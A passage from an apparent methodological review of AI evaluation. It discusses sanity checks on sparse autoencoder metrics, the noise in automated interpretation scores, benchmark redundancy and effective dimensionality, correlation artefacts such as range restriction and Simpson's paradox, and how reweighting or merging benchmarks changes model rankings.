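| Test | Original SAE | Shuffled directions | Random weights |
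|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| TPP | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| SCR | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| RAVEL (effect on other attributes) | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Three tests rated the scrambled SAE as highly as the original. They depend only on the encoder, so they can't detect a fault in the decoder, however many of them agree. RAVEL detected the damage, as any reconstruction metric would have. TPP and SCR also detected it, despite their other failings, which is a reason to replace them with better tests of the decoder instead of dropping them.

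The random SAE scored well below the original on every test, but on the first three it still reached 85% to 88% of the original's score. A reader who saw only its 0.745 on sae-probes might consider it a modest success. Chanin also cites a more pessimistic 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, in which baselines with random features matched trained SAEs on automated interpretation, sparse probing and causal editing. If random features can score well on all three, good scores on them are poor evidence that training discovered the model's real features. The two studies' results may differ because their baselines were built differently.

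### Disagreement among similar SAEs

Disagreement between metrics can also be misleading, because noise alone can produce it. The four SAEs from the long training runs differed in type and in how many latents they fired. Across these SAEs, Chanin found an average Spearman correlation of 0.44 between pairs of metrics. Across four very similar SAEs, the average was only 0.08. Even two versions of the same test, sparse probing with one latent and with ten, had a correlation of −0.4.

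Four SAEs are too few for any single correlation to mean much, so Chanin trained each of the four similar designs with three random seeds. All were Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested sets of latents that can each reconstruct the activations on their own, and they differed only in how many nested sets they used at each training step. The audit then split the variation in each of 34 metrics into differences between designs, differences between seeds and fluctuations during training. In simulations with pure noise, the share due to design exceeded 20% less than once in 1,000 trials. Only seven metrics passed that threshold:

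| Metric | Share of variation due to design |
|---|---|
| Fraction of latents that ever fire | 78% |
| Cosine similarity | 40% |
| Explained variance | 39% |
| Mean squared error | 39% |
| sae-probes, one latent | 27% |
| sae-probes, five latents | 25% |
| RAVEL (effect on other attributes) | 25% |

The audit classes the first four as reconstruction metrics, although the fraction of latents that ever fire is not really one. These seven metrics amount to about four separate measurements, because explained variance and mean squared error are linked by their formulas, cosine is closely related to both, and two rows are versions of sae-probes.

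For the other 27 metrics, conflicting rankings of these SAEs may be just noise. On nine of the 34 metrics, a different design scored best with each seed, fewer than the roughly 13 expected if winners were chosen at random.

Some of the disagreement may be real, though. Mean squared error ranked the design with one nested set first under all three seeds, while sae-probes with five latents consistently ranked the design with two nested sets first. Perhaps extra nested sets make reconstruction slightly worse but concepts easier to find. Nobody knows the true features of Gemma-2-2B, so the experiment can't show which design is better.

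### Automated interpretation scores

Automated interpretation has many steps, and each can affect the result. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured these effects by changing one step at a time for about 250 latents in each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They used four scores. In simulation, a language model predicts how strongly the latent fires on each token. In detection, it identifies which passages make the latent fire, and in fuzzing, it judges whether marked tokens are the ones that made the latent fire. Purity measures whether strong firing is confined to the concept described.

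The table shows each score's reliability when one step changed, for Pythia-160M and then Apertus-8B. Reliability here means the share of a score's variation that comes from stable differences between latents.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of passages | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Collection of text | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
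| Model that writes the descriptions | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

The first row is the most troubling because the choice of passages is arbitrary. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten best latents on one random draw of passages overlapped with the ten best on another about as often as two random lists would, or less. Low values in the second row are less troubling, since a latent that fires on computer code may not fire on Wikipedia. But van der Ben and colleagues found equally poor overlap for simulation between the Pile and C4, which both contain a lot of general web text.

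These results are compatible with Chanin's finding that the automated interpretation score varied by only 0.5% between runs, because Chanin's score was an average over 1,000 latents. If each latent's score had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.13, the error in the average would be only 0.004, which is what Chanin observed. The average can therefore be stable even if the individual scores are mostly noise, which matters to anyone who uses those scores to pick particular latents for study.

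Van der Ben and colleagues also found that choices of method accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of SAE did. On Pythia-160M, the random choice of passages accounted for 59% of the variation in simulation scores and the type of SAE for less than 7%. They conclude that comparisons between papers may reflect differences in method. This concern is justified when papers use different text collections or description models, which can shift every score in the same direction. The random choice of passages is less of a concern, because most of that error should cancel in an average over hundreds of latents.

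The four scores did not agree on which type of SAE was better. Matryoshka and standard SAEs differed by 0.44 standard deviations on simulation, but by only 0.10 on purity and 0.01 on fuzzing. Fuzzing was unreliable even when only the wording of the description changed, so the near-zero gap on fuzzing is weak evidence against a real difference.

### Near-copies among latents

An average over latents can also give extra weight to one finding, because an SAE may contain several near-copies of the same latent. Zhang and Wang (2026) studied more than 600 SAEs in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* and counted two latents as near-copies if the cosine between their decoder directions was at least 0.7. They ranked latents by dominance, the average share of an SAE's total activation that a latent contributes. In the median SAE, the most dominant quarter of latents averaged 1.64 times as many near-copies as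 all active latents did.

One SAE for Pythia-160M has a latent that fires on "the" and another that fires on words such as "their" and "whose". Adding either latent's decoder direction to the model's activations changed its output in nearly the same way, and the two directions have a cosine of 0.74. In a sample of text, the latents fired 316 and 57 times but only 7 times together. An automated interpretation score could count two accurate descriptions here without measuring how similar the latents' effects are.

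Several standard metrics can all miss this kind of duplication. When one direction is split among latents that fire at different times, the SAE can still reconstruct accurately, keep few latents firing at once, and have fewer latents that never fire. It then scores well on all three measures despite having fewer distinct directions than its size suggests. Extra reconstruction metrics would not expose the problem. Across 610 SAEs, Zhang and Wang found that mean squared error gave almost the same ranking as explained variance and cosine similarity, with absolute correlations of at least 0.97, so they reported only mean squared error in their main results.

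In their own interpretation test, a judge model reads the description of a latent and three passages, then tries to rank the passages by how strongly the latent fires on them. The judge got the order exactly right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest, compared with 16.7% for guessing. The gap is small and did not appear in every type of SAE, but it suggests that an unweighted average over all latents slightly overstates how well people can interpret the latents that matter most to the SAE.

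Zhang and Wang also tested the scoring methods on 80 artificial latents whose correct descriptions they knew. For each latent, they compared the correct description with one that swapped the cases of strong and moderate firing. Both descriptions were right about when the latent fired at all. The ordering test rated the correct description higher for all 80 latents, and an older method that predicts the strength of firing did so for 67. Methods that predict only whether a latent fires did so for at most 22. This shows why two yes-or-no scores can agree on a wrong description, since neither takes into account how strongly the latent fires. Zhang and Wang designed the comparison to expose this weakness, so it does not measure how often such errors occur in real descriptions.

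## How measured redundancy depends on the models, the detail and the noise

The same two benchmarks can look redundant in one study and distinct in another because the studies used different models. MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MuSR, a set of questions about long stories, correlate at about 0.5 across the 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Sha and Zhao found a correlation of −0.64 among 188 of those models. The level of detail in the scores, random noise and how closely the models are related can also change the result.

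### The choice of models

Correlations usually fall when a study includes only models of similar ability, an effect known as range restriction. Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.8, and a study selects models in a way that halves the spread of one score. The correlation falls to

0.8 × 0.5 / √(1 − 0.8² + 0.8² × 0.5²) ≈ 0.55

Selecting models by their score on one benchmark weakens its correlation with another, but selecting them by their total on both can make the correlation negative. This is because models with equal totals can differ only by doing better on one benchmark and worse on the other. For example, if two scores each have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.5, their sum has a variance of 3 and their difference a variance of 1. The correlation equals (3 − 1) / (3 + 1). If a study keeps only models with similar totals, so that the variance of the sum drops to 0.22 while the variance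 of the difference stays at 1, the correlation becomes (0.22 − 1) / (0.22 + 1), or −0.64.

Sha and Zhao describe the reversal for MATH and MuSR as an instance of Simpson's paradox, which *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025) defines as an association that reverses or disappears when the data are split into subgroups by a confounding variable. The proposed confounder is model size. Larger models tend to do better on both benchmarks, so a mixture of sizes could show a positive correlation even if, among models of equal size, those better at one benchmark tended to be worse at the other.

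| Models | Correlation of MATH and MuSR | After controlling for size |
|---|---|---|
| Full leaderboard | about 0.5 | 0.32 |
| Selected 188 | −0.635 | −0.625 |

The 0.32 figure comes from the 3,502 models whose size Sha and Zhao could determine. Size explains part of the positive correlation but almost none of the negative one. If size caused the reversal, controlling for it would make the correlation across the full leaderboard negative, but the correlation stays positive. It was also positive in all seven subsets of that leaderboard that Sha and Zhao checked, some of which grouped models by size.

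Selection bias is a more plausible explanation for the apparent trade-off between MATH and MuSR. The sample consists of the 188 models with public results for each subtask, and it over-represents well-known models. If models become well known for being good at either mathematics or stories, those that are bad at both rarely enter the sample, and the rest appear to show a trade-off, an effect known as Berkson's paradox. Sha and Zhao don't report testing this explanation. They advise people choosing among models with 14 to 35 billion parameters to expect that models with higher MATH scores will tend to have lower MuSR scores, but that advice relies on 111 of the selected models and may not hold for others.

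*Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) provides a clearer case of Simpson's paradox. It compared how similarly a model represents two languages with how well the model recognises names in one after training on the other. The correlation was between 0.37 and 0.60 within each of three models but −0.18 when the study pooled their results. The model with the highest similarity scores was the worst at recognising names, and this difference between models outweighed the positive correlation within each.

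Effective dimensionality (ED) also depends on the models. Sha and Zhao sorted the full leaderboard by average score and calculated the ED of its six benchmarks in overlapping groups of 500 models. ED was 2.65 for the weakest models, 1.40 for the upper middle and 2.52 for the strongest. ED still declined after they scaled each benchmark to equal variance within each group, so changes in the spread of scores don't explain the decline. They suggest that the strongest models differ more because their developers use more varied training methods.

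Their conclusion that scores become more positively correlated in the upper middle is also doubtful. Models in one group have similar averages, so a model that does better on some benchmarks must usually do worse on others. ED is calculated from squared correlations, so a strong trade-off lowers it as much as strong agreement does. For six equally scaled benchmarks, an ED of 1.40 requires a typical correlation of about 0.81 in size, but many pairs could be negatively correlated. For example, three benchmarks might rise together as the other three fall. Someone choosing between these models would then need a benchmark from each set, even though the low ED suggests redundancy. The signed correlations within each group would show whether the benchmarks agree or trade off.

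A single unusual model can also affect the result. When Sha and Zhao added one randomly chosen early agent to the later agents on SWE-bench Verified, ED rose in 86% of trials.

### The level of detail

MMLU-Pro has an ED of 1.1 when Sha and Zhao use its 14 subject averages, but 6.8 when they use individual questions and 47 models. With 118 models, the question-level figure is 20.8.

Averaging can produce such a gap even if a test measures only one ability. Suppose a test has 14 subjects with 100 questions each, and every pair of questions correlates at 0.1 across a very large population of models. The 1,400 questions have an ED of 93. Averaging 100 questions cancels most of what is peculiar to each, so two subject averages correlate at

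100 × 0.1 / (1 + 99 × 0.1) ≈ 0.92

The 14 averages therefore have an ED of about 1.2. Neither figure is wrong, but the first mostly reflects noise in single questions.

Category scores can also make a benchmark look more varied. For BFCL, which tests calls to software functions, the second principal component explains 26% of the variance in category scores but only 5% of the variance in individual results. This is probably because averaging gives a small, unusual category as much weight as a large one. Sha and Zhao argue that category scores inflate dimensionality in general, but their figures for MMLU-Pro show the opposite.

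#### Pass-or-fail results

Individual results are usually a pass or a fail, which weakens correlations further. Suppose 90% of models pass an easy task, 10% pass a hard one, and every model that passes the hard task also passes the easy one. One ability could explain all the results, but the correlation between the two tasks is only 0.11 because most models that pass the easy task fail the hard one. The pair therefore has an ED of 1.98 out of a possible 2.

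Sha and Zhao measured this effect by converting the six leaderboard scores to passes and fails. ED rose from 1.66 to 2.65 with a pass mark of 30%, and to 2.96 with a pass mark of 40%. In simulations with a known number of abilities, ED overestimated that number by a factor of 1.5 to 8.

Tetrachoric correlation is designed for pass/fail data. It assumes that a model passes a task when a hidden, normally distributed quantity exceeds a threshold, and it estimates the correlation between the hidden quantities for two tasks. If half the models pass each task, an ordinary correlation of 0.59 corresponds to a tetrachoric correlation of 0.8. Using it roughly halved the ED values, from 28.9 to about 16 for BigCodeBench and from 7.9 to about 4 for SWE-bench Verified. The estimates become unstable when there are few models, or when nearly all of them pass a task or nearly all fail it.

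In a permutation test, which shuffles each task's results among the models, only eight BigCodeBench components exceeded the chance level. The first was 12 times that level, but the eighth was only 1.03 times. Shuffling removes every relationship between tasks, including those that arise because some tasks are easy and others hard. A component that only separates easy tasks from hard ones can therefore pass the test without representing another ability.

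Pass-or-fail data can also create false trends. Tasks that nearly every agent solves contribute little variation, so ED can fall as success rates rise even if newer agents are no more alike. On SWE-bench Verified, ED fell by 28% as the agents' average success rate rose from 25% to 66%, but the trend disappeared when Sha and Zhao used only the 70 tasks whose variance had barely changed.

### Noise

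Random errors increase the variance of each score but, if they are independent, leave the covariance between scores unchanged. They therefore weaken the correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

Two measures of the same ability, each with a reliability of 0.7, correlate at only 0.7. Each explains 49% of the other's variance, so a study could describe the remaining 51% as unique when it is all due to noise.

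The formula also limits how much of a benchmark's variance can be noise. A true correlation can't exceed 1, so if the errors in BBH and MMLU-Pro are independent, their observed correlation of 0.96 means that each has a reliability of at least 0.96², or 0.92. By the same reasoning, RealWorldQA, the benchmark of everyday photographs that Navasardyan and Davtyan found hardest to predict, has a reliability of at least about 0.57, because its correlation with ERQA is 0.758. Noise can then account for at most about 43% of its variance, which is less than the 68% that the other benchmarks failed to predict.

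The number of questions is not the main problem either. RealWorldQA has 765 questions and an average score of 68, so the choice of questions gives each score a standard error of about 1.7 points. This noise accounts for less than 4% of the variance across models, where the standard deviation is 9.0 points. Differences in prompts and rules for reading answers could add more noise. Navasardyan and Davtyan had to use the median of conflicting published values for 25 scores in their matrix.

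Range restriction makes noise matter more. If a benchmark has a reliability of 0.9 and a study selects models with only a quarter of the original variance in true scores, the reliability drops to 0.69. This may be one reason why Zhang and colleagues needed more questions to rank the top 50 models than the bottom 50. For the top models on RealWorldQA, they needed nearly 80% of the questions to reproduce the full ranking closely.

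#### Correcting for noise

Dividing an observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities should recover the true correlation, but this correction works badly when the reliabilities are uncertain. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, tried it on two measures of how hard a training image is for a neural network. They used two training runs and calculated a correlation for each of 100 image classes. In 70 classes the corrected correlation had an absolute value above 1, which is impossible for a true correlation, and the largest was about 24,000. Some estimated reliabilities were so close to zero that dividing by them gave enormous results.

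Li and Ni propose correcting the correlation only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and dividing by the upper ends of their confidence intervals to avoid overcorrecting. With all 50,000 images, this raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.88. In simulations with 500 units, it more than halved the mean squared error. Studies of whole benchmarks often have only about 50 models, so their reliability estimates will usually be worse.

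The correction also assumes that the two measures have independent errors. When Li and Ni calculated both measures from the same training run, the errors correlated at 0.28, which inflated the observed correlation. They avoided this by taking the two measures from different runs.

A benchmark can be reliable and still differ from other benchmarks because of a fault that recurs on every run. In the study by Desai and colleagues, the instructions for the reasoning test bAbI required one-word answers, although 52 of its 1,000 questions needed two words. On those questions, 47 of the models scored zero. Desai and colleagues excluded bAbI because its ranking seemed to depend on whether models followed the answer format.

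A shared format can also make different tests look alike. Desai and colleagues used a regression to compare how format and subject affect the correlations among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. A pair's correlation rose by 0.275 if the two benchmarks shared a format (multiple choice, exact-match answers or grading by a judge model) and by 0.138 if they shared a subject.

### Related models

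Many rows in a score matrix represent related models. Developers often make a new model by fine-tuning an existing one or training it further, and the new model keeps many of the original's strengths and weaknesses. Of the 51 models that Navasardyan and Davtyan compared, 19 are Qwen models or fine-tunes of them, and another nine are different sizes of InternVL3.5. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) reports median correlations of 0.68 to 0.78 between the results of related models in three collections.

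Most confidence intervals for correlations assume that the rows are independent, so they come out too narrow. Suppose 50 models belong to ten families of five, and 80% of the variance on each of two unrelated benchmarks lies between families. The variance of their observed correlation is then about

1 + (5 − 1) × 0.8 × 0.8 = 3.56

times what it would be for unrelated models. The 50 models count as only 14. With 50 independent models, two unrelated benchmarks would rarely correlate beyond ±0.28 by chance, but with 14 the limit is ±0.53.

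Desai and colleagues corrected for this with a cluster bootstrap. Their 53 models came from 31 families, so they repeatedly drew whole families at random and recalculated the correlations each time. BBQ accuracy was still closer to reasoning tests than to other bias tests. But for their analysis of individual answers, they resampled questions instead of models. Some of the resulting intervals were extremely narrow, such as 0.0319 to 0.0326, but they describe how the results might vary with different questions, not with different models. *OmniVCBench* (2026), a biology benchmark tested on 11 models, also notes that resampling its source papers does not increase the number of independent models.

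How much the intervals widen depends on the data. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compared models' research proposals, and its intervals were 11% to 27% wider when it grouped comparisons that shared background literature. In *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026), grouping conversations by the pair of models involved made some intervals about 1.5 times as wide. Neither study grouped models by family, so these figures show only that ignoring dependence can matter.

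A simpler check is to leave out one model family at a time. *OmniVCBench* did this for the correlation between its multiple-choice and open-ended scores, which stayed between 0.92 and 0.97. The check can reveal a result that depends on one family, but it doesn't correct the confidence interval.

Including related models can also make scores look easier to predict. When Navasardyan and Davtyan predicted the scores of Cosmos-Reason1-7B, their regression had already used its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and two other fine-tunes of that base. Their R² values may therefore overstate how well the regression would predict the scores of a model from a new family. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) ran a stricter test that held out an entire family, such as all the Qwen models.

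Linguists have the same problem with related languages. *Computational Typology* (2025) explains that giving each language family its own average ignores the structure within families, so researchers increasingly use family trees. This may also be possible for AI models, since *PhyloLM* (2024) correctly reconstructed the family tree of five Mistral models by comparing their outputs. A tree is less suitable for merged models, which combine the weights of two or more parents.

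### Abilities that improve together

Even with independent models and perfectly reliable scores, two benchmarks can correlate because current training improves separate abilities together. Researchers could test this directly for the two pointing benchmarks, RefSpatial and Where2Place, by training copies of one model on different tasks. They would train some copies to find described objects (the skill RefSpatial tests), some to find free space (part of what Where2Place tests), and some on an equal amount of unrelated material. If training on free space raised only the Where2Place score, the benchmarks would measure at least partly separate abilities, however strongly they correlate now. If both scores rose, the models might have learned a shared spatial skill or just become better at writing image coordinates. Training another group only to write coordinates would help distinguish those explanations.

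Researchers could run a rougher version of this experiment with existing models. Ten of the 51 models in Navasardyan and Davtyan's matrix are fine-tunes of another model in it, so each one's scores could be compared with those of the model it was tuned from. Gains on both benchmarks would be hard to interpret because developers often train several spatial skills at once. A gain on only one benchmark would be more informative, especially if the difference recurred in repeated runs. New models with unusual training data would help for the same reason, whereas another fine-tune on the usual mixture would probably repeat the existing correlation.

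## What redundant benchmarks do to averages and rankings

Suppose model X scores 80, 80 and 55 on three tests, model Y scores 65, 65 and 80, and the first two tests are near-duplicates. X has the higher plain average, 71.7 to 70. If an evaluator merges the duplicates into one score, Y leads 72.5 to 67.5. The plain average gives two-thirds of the weight to the skill the duplicates measure, and merging them reduces that to half. X scores 15 points higher than Y on that skill and 25 points lower on the other, so X leads only when the duplicated skill has more than 62.5% of the weight.

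Researchers look for this effect in real suites by keeping the models' scores fixed, changing which tests are included or how they are weighted, and seeing how the ranking changes.

### Merging and removing benchmarks

Navasardyan and Davtyan averaged 12 robotics and spatial benchmarks, which included two near-duplicate pairs. When they replaced each pair with its mean and averaged the resulting ten columns, 22 of the 51 models moved three or more places in the ranking. MiMo-Embodied-7B fell nine places and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 fell eight, while GPT-4o rose nine and Claude Sonnet 4 rose eight. The models that rose were relatively weak at pointing and stronger elsewhere.

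Merging cut each pair's share of the weight from 2/12 to 1/10, but the pointing pair probably caused more of the movement. In an average of raw scores, benchmarks whose scores vary more have more influence. Scoring one standard deviation above the mean on Where2Place raises a model's 12-benchmark average by 1.65 points, while doing the same on CV-Bench raises it by 0.51 points.

Any change in weights will move some models in the ranking, and the study has no control that merged two pairs of unrelated benchmarks. The count of 22 therefore doesn't show how much of the movement is due to double counting. The direction of the moves is better evidence, since a model built for robotics lost places when pointing counted for less.

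MMLU-Pro ranks models almost exactly as BBH does. When Sha and Zhao removed MMLU-Pro from the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, the new ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.946 with the old one. Yet the top model fell to fourth place, a model based on Qwen2.5-72B took first, and 1,477 of the 4,576 models moved by more than 100 places.

These results are compatible because the list is so long. Kendall's correlation is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 0.946 means that about 2.7% of pairs switched order. Each model belongs to 4,575 pairs, so on average it switched order with about 124 other models, and moves of more than 100 places are unsurprising. If the models' averages were spread evenly over 45 points, about 100 models would fall within each point. A model that scored five points higher than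 its neighbours on one of six tests would lose a point relative to them if that test were removed.

Removing a distinctive benchmark changes the ranking more. Without IFEval, the correlation with the original ranking was 0.83, so about 8.5% of pairs switched order. Sha and Zhao also looked for the four benchmarks that best reproduce the six-benchmark ranking, and the best set included both BBH and MMLU-Pro. This makes sense because the six-benchmark average counts their shared content twice, and a smaller suite can match the full ranking closely by reproducing that double counting.

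### Near-ties

Two versions of a benchmark can give very similar results overall but rank close competitors differently. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, studied this by keeping the half of each benchmark's questions that least favoured any model family, such as Qwen or Llama, among models of similar estimated ability. They reweighted these questions so that each subject and difficulty level counted as much as before. For comparison, they drew 1,000 random halves with the same make-up.

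The near-tied pairs in the table are models from different families and developers whose original scores were within one percentage point.

| Benchmark | Kendall correlation with full ranking | Near-tied pairs reversed | Median for random halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.924 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BBH | 0.915 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 0.930 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 0.948 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
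| WinoGrande | 0.900 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

Across all pairs from different families, only 2.5% to 4.2% reversed. On MMLU-Pro, however, the selected half reproduced leads of under one point only slightly more often than chance. The last column shows that having fewer questions explains part of this, and all of it on WinoGrande. No family gained consistently across benchmarks. The excluded questions may also have measured real differences between families, so the new order isn't necessarily fairer.

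Some rankings change less when the metrics are reweighted. In *FinTrace* (2026), a test of how models use financial tools, a judge model supplies six of the nine metrics. Giving the judged and the automatically computed metrics equal weight reversed the order of only about 1% of model pairs and left the same five models at the top. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026) found the same top four models under every combination of metrics it tested, but the order of the first three depended on the weights.

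### Random weights

Sha and Zhao also drew 10,000 sets of random weights for the six leaderboard benchmarks. A setting called α controls how far the weights stray from equality. The middle column gives the standard deviation of each weight around its average of 16.7%:

| α | Spread of each weight | Draws in which the leader changed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 points | 12% |
| 5 | 7 points | 19% |
| 1 | 14 points | 38% |
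| 0.1 | 29 points | 63% |

When weights were drawn at random with α = 1, which makes every possible set of weights equally likely, 23 different models took first place at least once. The model that won most often ranks only 441st on MATH. Sha and Zhao conclude that first place is a matter of convention. That seems too strong, since that model still won 62% of the draws against 4,575 others.

They also attribute these changes to redundancy, but the leader changes because the benchmarks disagree. If all six benchmarks ranked the models identically, no set of positive weights could change the leader. Moving weight between BBH and MMLU-Pro has little effect for the same reason. Redundancy instead tilts the equal-weight average towards the duplicated skill.

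### How well one average can follow two benchmarks

When two benchmarks disagree, no single score can follow both closely. Let s₁ and s₂ be the scores on two benchmarks, each scaled to a variance of 1, and let r be their correlation. Let c be any overall score, also with a variance of 1. Then

corr(c, s₁) + corr(c, s₂) = cov(c, s₁ + s₂)

A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of c is 1, and that of s₁ + s₂ is √(2 + 2r), so the two correlations add up to at most √(2 + 2r). The lower of them is at most half of that:

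lower correlation ≤ √((1 + r) / 2)

The equal-weight average reaches this ceiling because it is proportional to s₁ + s₂. The ceiling is 0.99 for r = 0.96, 0.87 for r = 0.5, and 0.71 for r = 0.

Duplicate benchmarks keep a suite's average from tracking its distinct benchmarks as well as it could. Suppose two benchmarks have uncorrelated scores with equal variance, and a suite includes the first one twice. The average then correlates at 0.89 with the duplicated benchmark but only 0.45 with the other. Merging the copies makes both correlations 0.71.

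Sha and Zhao state the theorem for Pearson correlations and weighted averages but apply it to Spearman correlations. Among 188 selected models, MATH and MuSR have a Spearman correlation of −0.64, which gives a ceiling of 0.42. Using Spearman values is valid if the ceiling is also read as a Spearman correlation, because the proof works for any overall score and therefore for ranks. A ceiling calculated this way does not limit the Pearson correlations, and an equal-weight average of scores may not reach it. Across the full leaderboard, the correlation is about 0.5 and the ceiling is 0.87.

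### Diversity and stability

In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) argued that a method's success depends partly on which tasks its field happens to adopt. They ranked about 55 models on every combination of tasks from SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language tests. The 70 combinations of four tasks produced six different winners and almost 60 different top-three rankings. In VTAB, a suite of 19 image tasks, each of the three task categories had a different winner. Two of VTAB's tasks, counting objects and judging distance, used the same images, which gave that kind of image extra weight.

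Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, measured the problem more systematically. Their diversity score is 0 when every task ranks the models identically and close to 1 when the rankings are unrelated. To measure stability, they calculated the effect of replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones. If a share α of the answers stays intact, a model's expected score s becomes

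αs + (1 − α)p

where p is the score expected on the randomised answers. Since p is the same for every model, the order on that task doesn't change, but the gaps between models shrink by the factor α. In an average over several tasks, this is the same as giving the task less weight. Zhang and Hardt searched for the noise levels that would disturb the overall ranking most, and allowed a task to lose 99% of its weight or more.

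| Suite | Diversity | Pairs of models reversed | Largest move, as a share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard, first version | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |

Across the plotted suites, diversity correlated at 0.96 with the share of pairs reversed and at 0.77 with the largest move. These correlations appear to include two artificial extremes, random scores and one task copied 100 times, which would strengthen them. More diverse suites should still have less stable rankings, because if one model beats another on every task, no positive weights can reverse their order, and diverse tasks produce fewer such clear wins.

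The leaderboard's high diversity may partly reflect the choice of models. Zhang and Hardt used only its top 100, and selecting models by their average score can make tasks disagree more. They also searched for the worst case. But even when every task kept at least half its weight, the search reversed the order of 13% of the leaderboard's model pairs and moved one model by 45% of the list's length.

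A suite made of one task copied 100 times gives perfectly stable rankings, so stability alone doesn't make a suite good. A suite of near-duplicates would pass every test that weights its tasks at random, even though it measures only one skill.

Replacing scores with ranks doesn't remove the instability. Some suites rank models by how often each one beats the others, so adding a model can change the order of the existing ones. Suppose models A and B are tied on a suite of nine tasks. If B beats a new model on all nine and A beats it on only six, B moves ahead, even though no result among the original models has changed. Zhang and Hardt tested 11 suites of this kind. In more than half of them, adding lower-ranked models could move one of the top models by at least half the length of the list.

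### Weights that allow for duplicates

One response is to require that copying a task not change the ranking. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proposed Nash averaging, which takes its weights from an imaginary game where one player picks models and an opponent picks tasks. Each model or task is weighted by how often it would be picked at equilibrium. A copied task gives the opponent no new option, so the other ratings stay the same. On a set of Atari games, this method ranked human players level with the best AI systems of the time.

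Real benchmarks are rarely exact copies of each other, but near-copies can distort ratings too. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) added up to 1,000 slightly varied copies of prompts that one Gemini model handled badly. Elo ratings grew steadily more distorted, while ratings based on a similar game changed much less.

*Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) proposes a way to weight tasks when some are near-copies of others. The designer of a suite places the tasks in a space where similar tasks are close together and chooses a radius. The method gives the same amount of weight to every point within that radius of at least one task, then splits each point's weight equally among the tasks in range. Tasks that are close together therefore share weight, while an isolated task receives all the weight from the points around it.

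The choice of radius can decide the winner. The three tests from the opening example could lie on a line, with the near-duplicates one unit apart and the third test far away. With a radius of 0.5, the tests share no votes, each gets a third of the weight, and X leads by 71.7 to 70. With a radius of 1, the near-duplicates together get 60% of the weight, and Y leads by 71 to 70. The designer must also decide how to measure the distance between tasks, which Berriaud and Wattenhofer leave open.

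Recalculating the averages can show that a ranking depends on such choices, but it can't show which weights are right, so Navasardyan and Davtyan do not call their merged ranking the correct one. A company whose robots mainly pick up objects might want pointing to count for more than 2/12 of the average, while one that wants a model to describe scenes might want it to count for almost nothing. Data on how well each model performs the intended job would help settle the weights, but none of the 12 benchmarks measures success at a physical task.

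## Choosing and reporting metrics that add information

The right weights for a suite depend on what the scores are for, and so does the right choice of metrics. A procedure for choosing them has seven steps:

1. State the claim that the scores should support.
2. Remove metrics that the others determine by formula.
3. Check the reliability of each remaining metric.
4. Correlate the metrics across the models that the claim covers.
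5. Group metrics that overlap, and select from the groups.
6. Test the selection on models released later.
7. Report the selection and what it left out.

A hypothetical company builds robots that fetch objects and reports six scores for its vision model. Two come from the pointing tests RefSpatial and Where2Place. Three come from VSI-Bench (questions about video), BLINK (comparing images) and MindCube (combining two to four views of a scene). The sixth is the average of the other five. The benchmarks are real, and Navasardyan and Davtyan published enough data to work through most of the steps with them.

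### From the claim to the candidates

The company wants to claim that its model points more accurately than other models small enough to run on a robot, and that it understands scenes better from several images or a video. To support this claim, it needs at least one pointing test and at least one test of scene understanding from multiple images or video. The claim shouldn't mention fetching, because none of the benchmarks measures it.

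The average is the first metric to drop, because it can be calculated from the other five scores. No formula connects those five, but the two pointing tests use the same scoring method, which counts an answer as right if the point falls inside a target area of the image.

The next step is to check how reliable the scores are. Where2Place has 100 questions and RefSpatial has 200, so at their average scores the choice of questions gives standard errors of about 4.9 and 3.2 points. This noise makes up roughly 6% and 3% of the variance in scores across models, compared with under 1% for BLINK and MindCube, which have thousands of questions. The company would still have to repeat its runs with different prompts to measure other kinds of noise.

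If the claim depends on a metric that fails this check, adding questions to the metric is better than dropping it. When the choice of questions causes half of a metric's variance, doubling the number of questions raises its reliability from 0.5 to 0.67.

### Correlations among the relevant models

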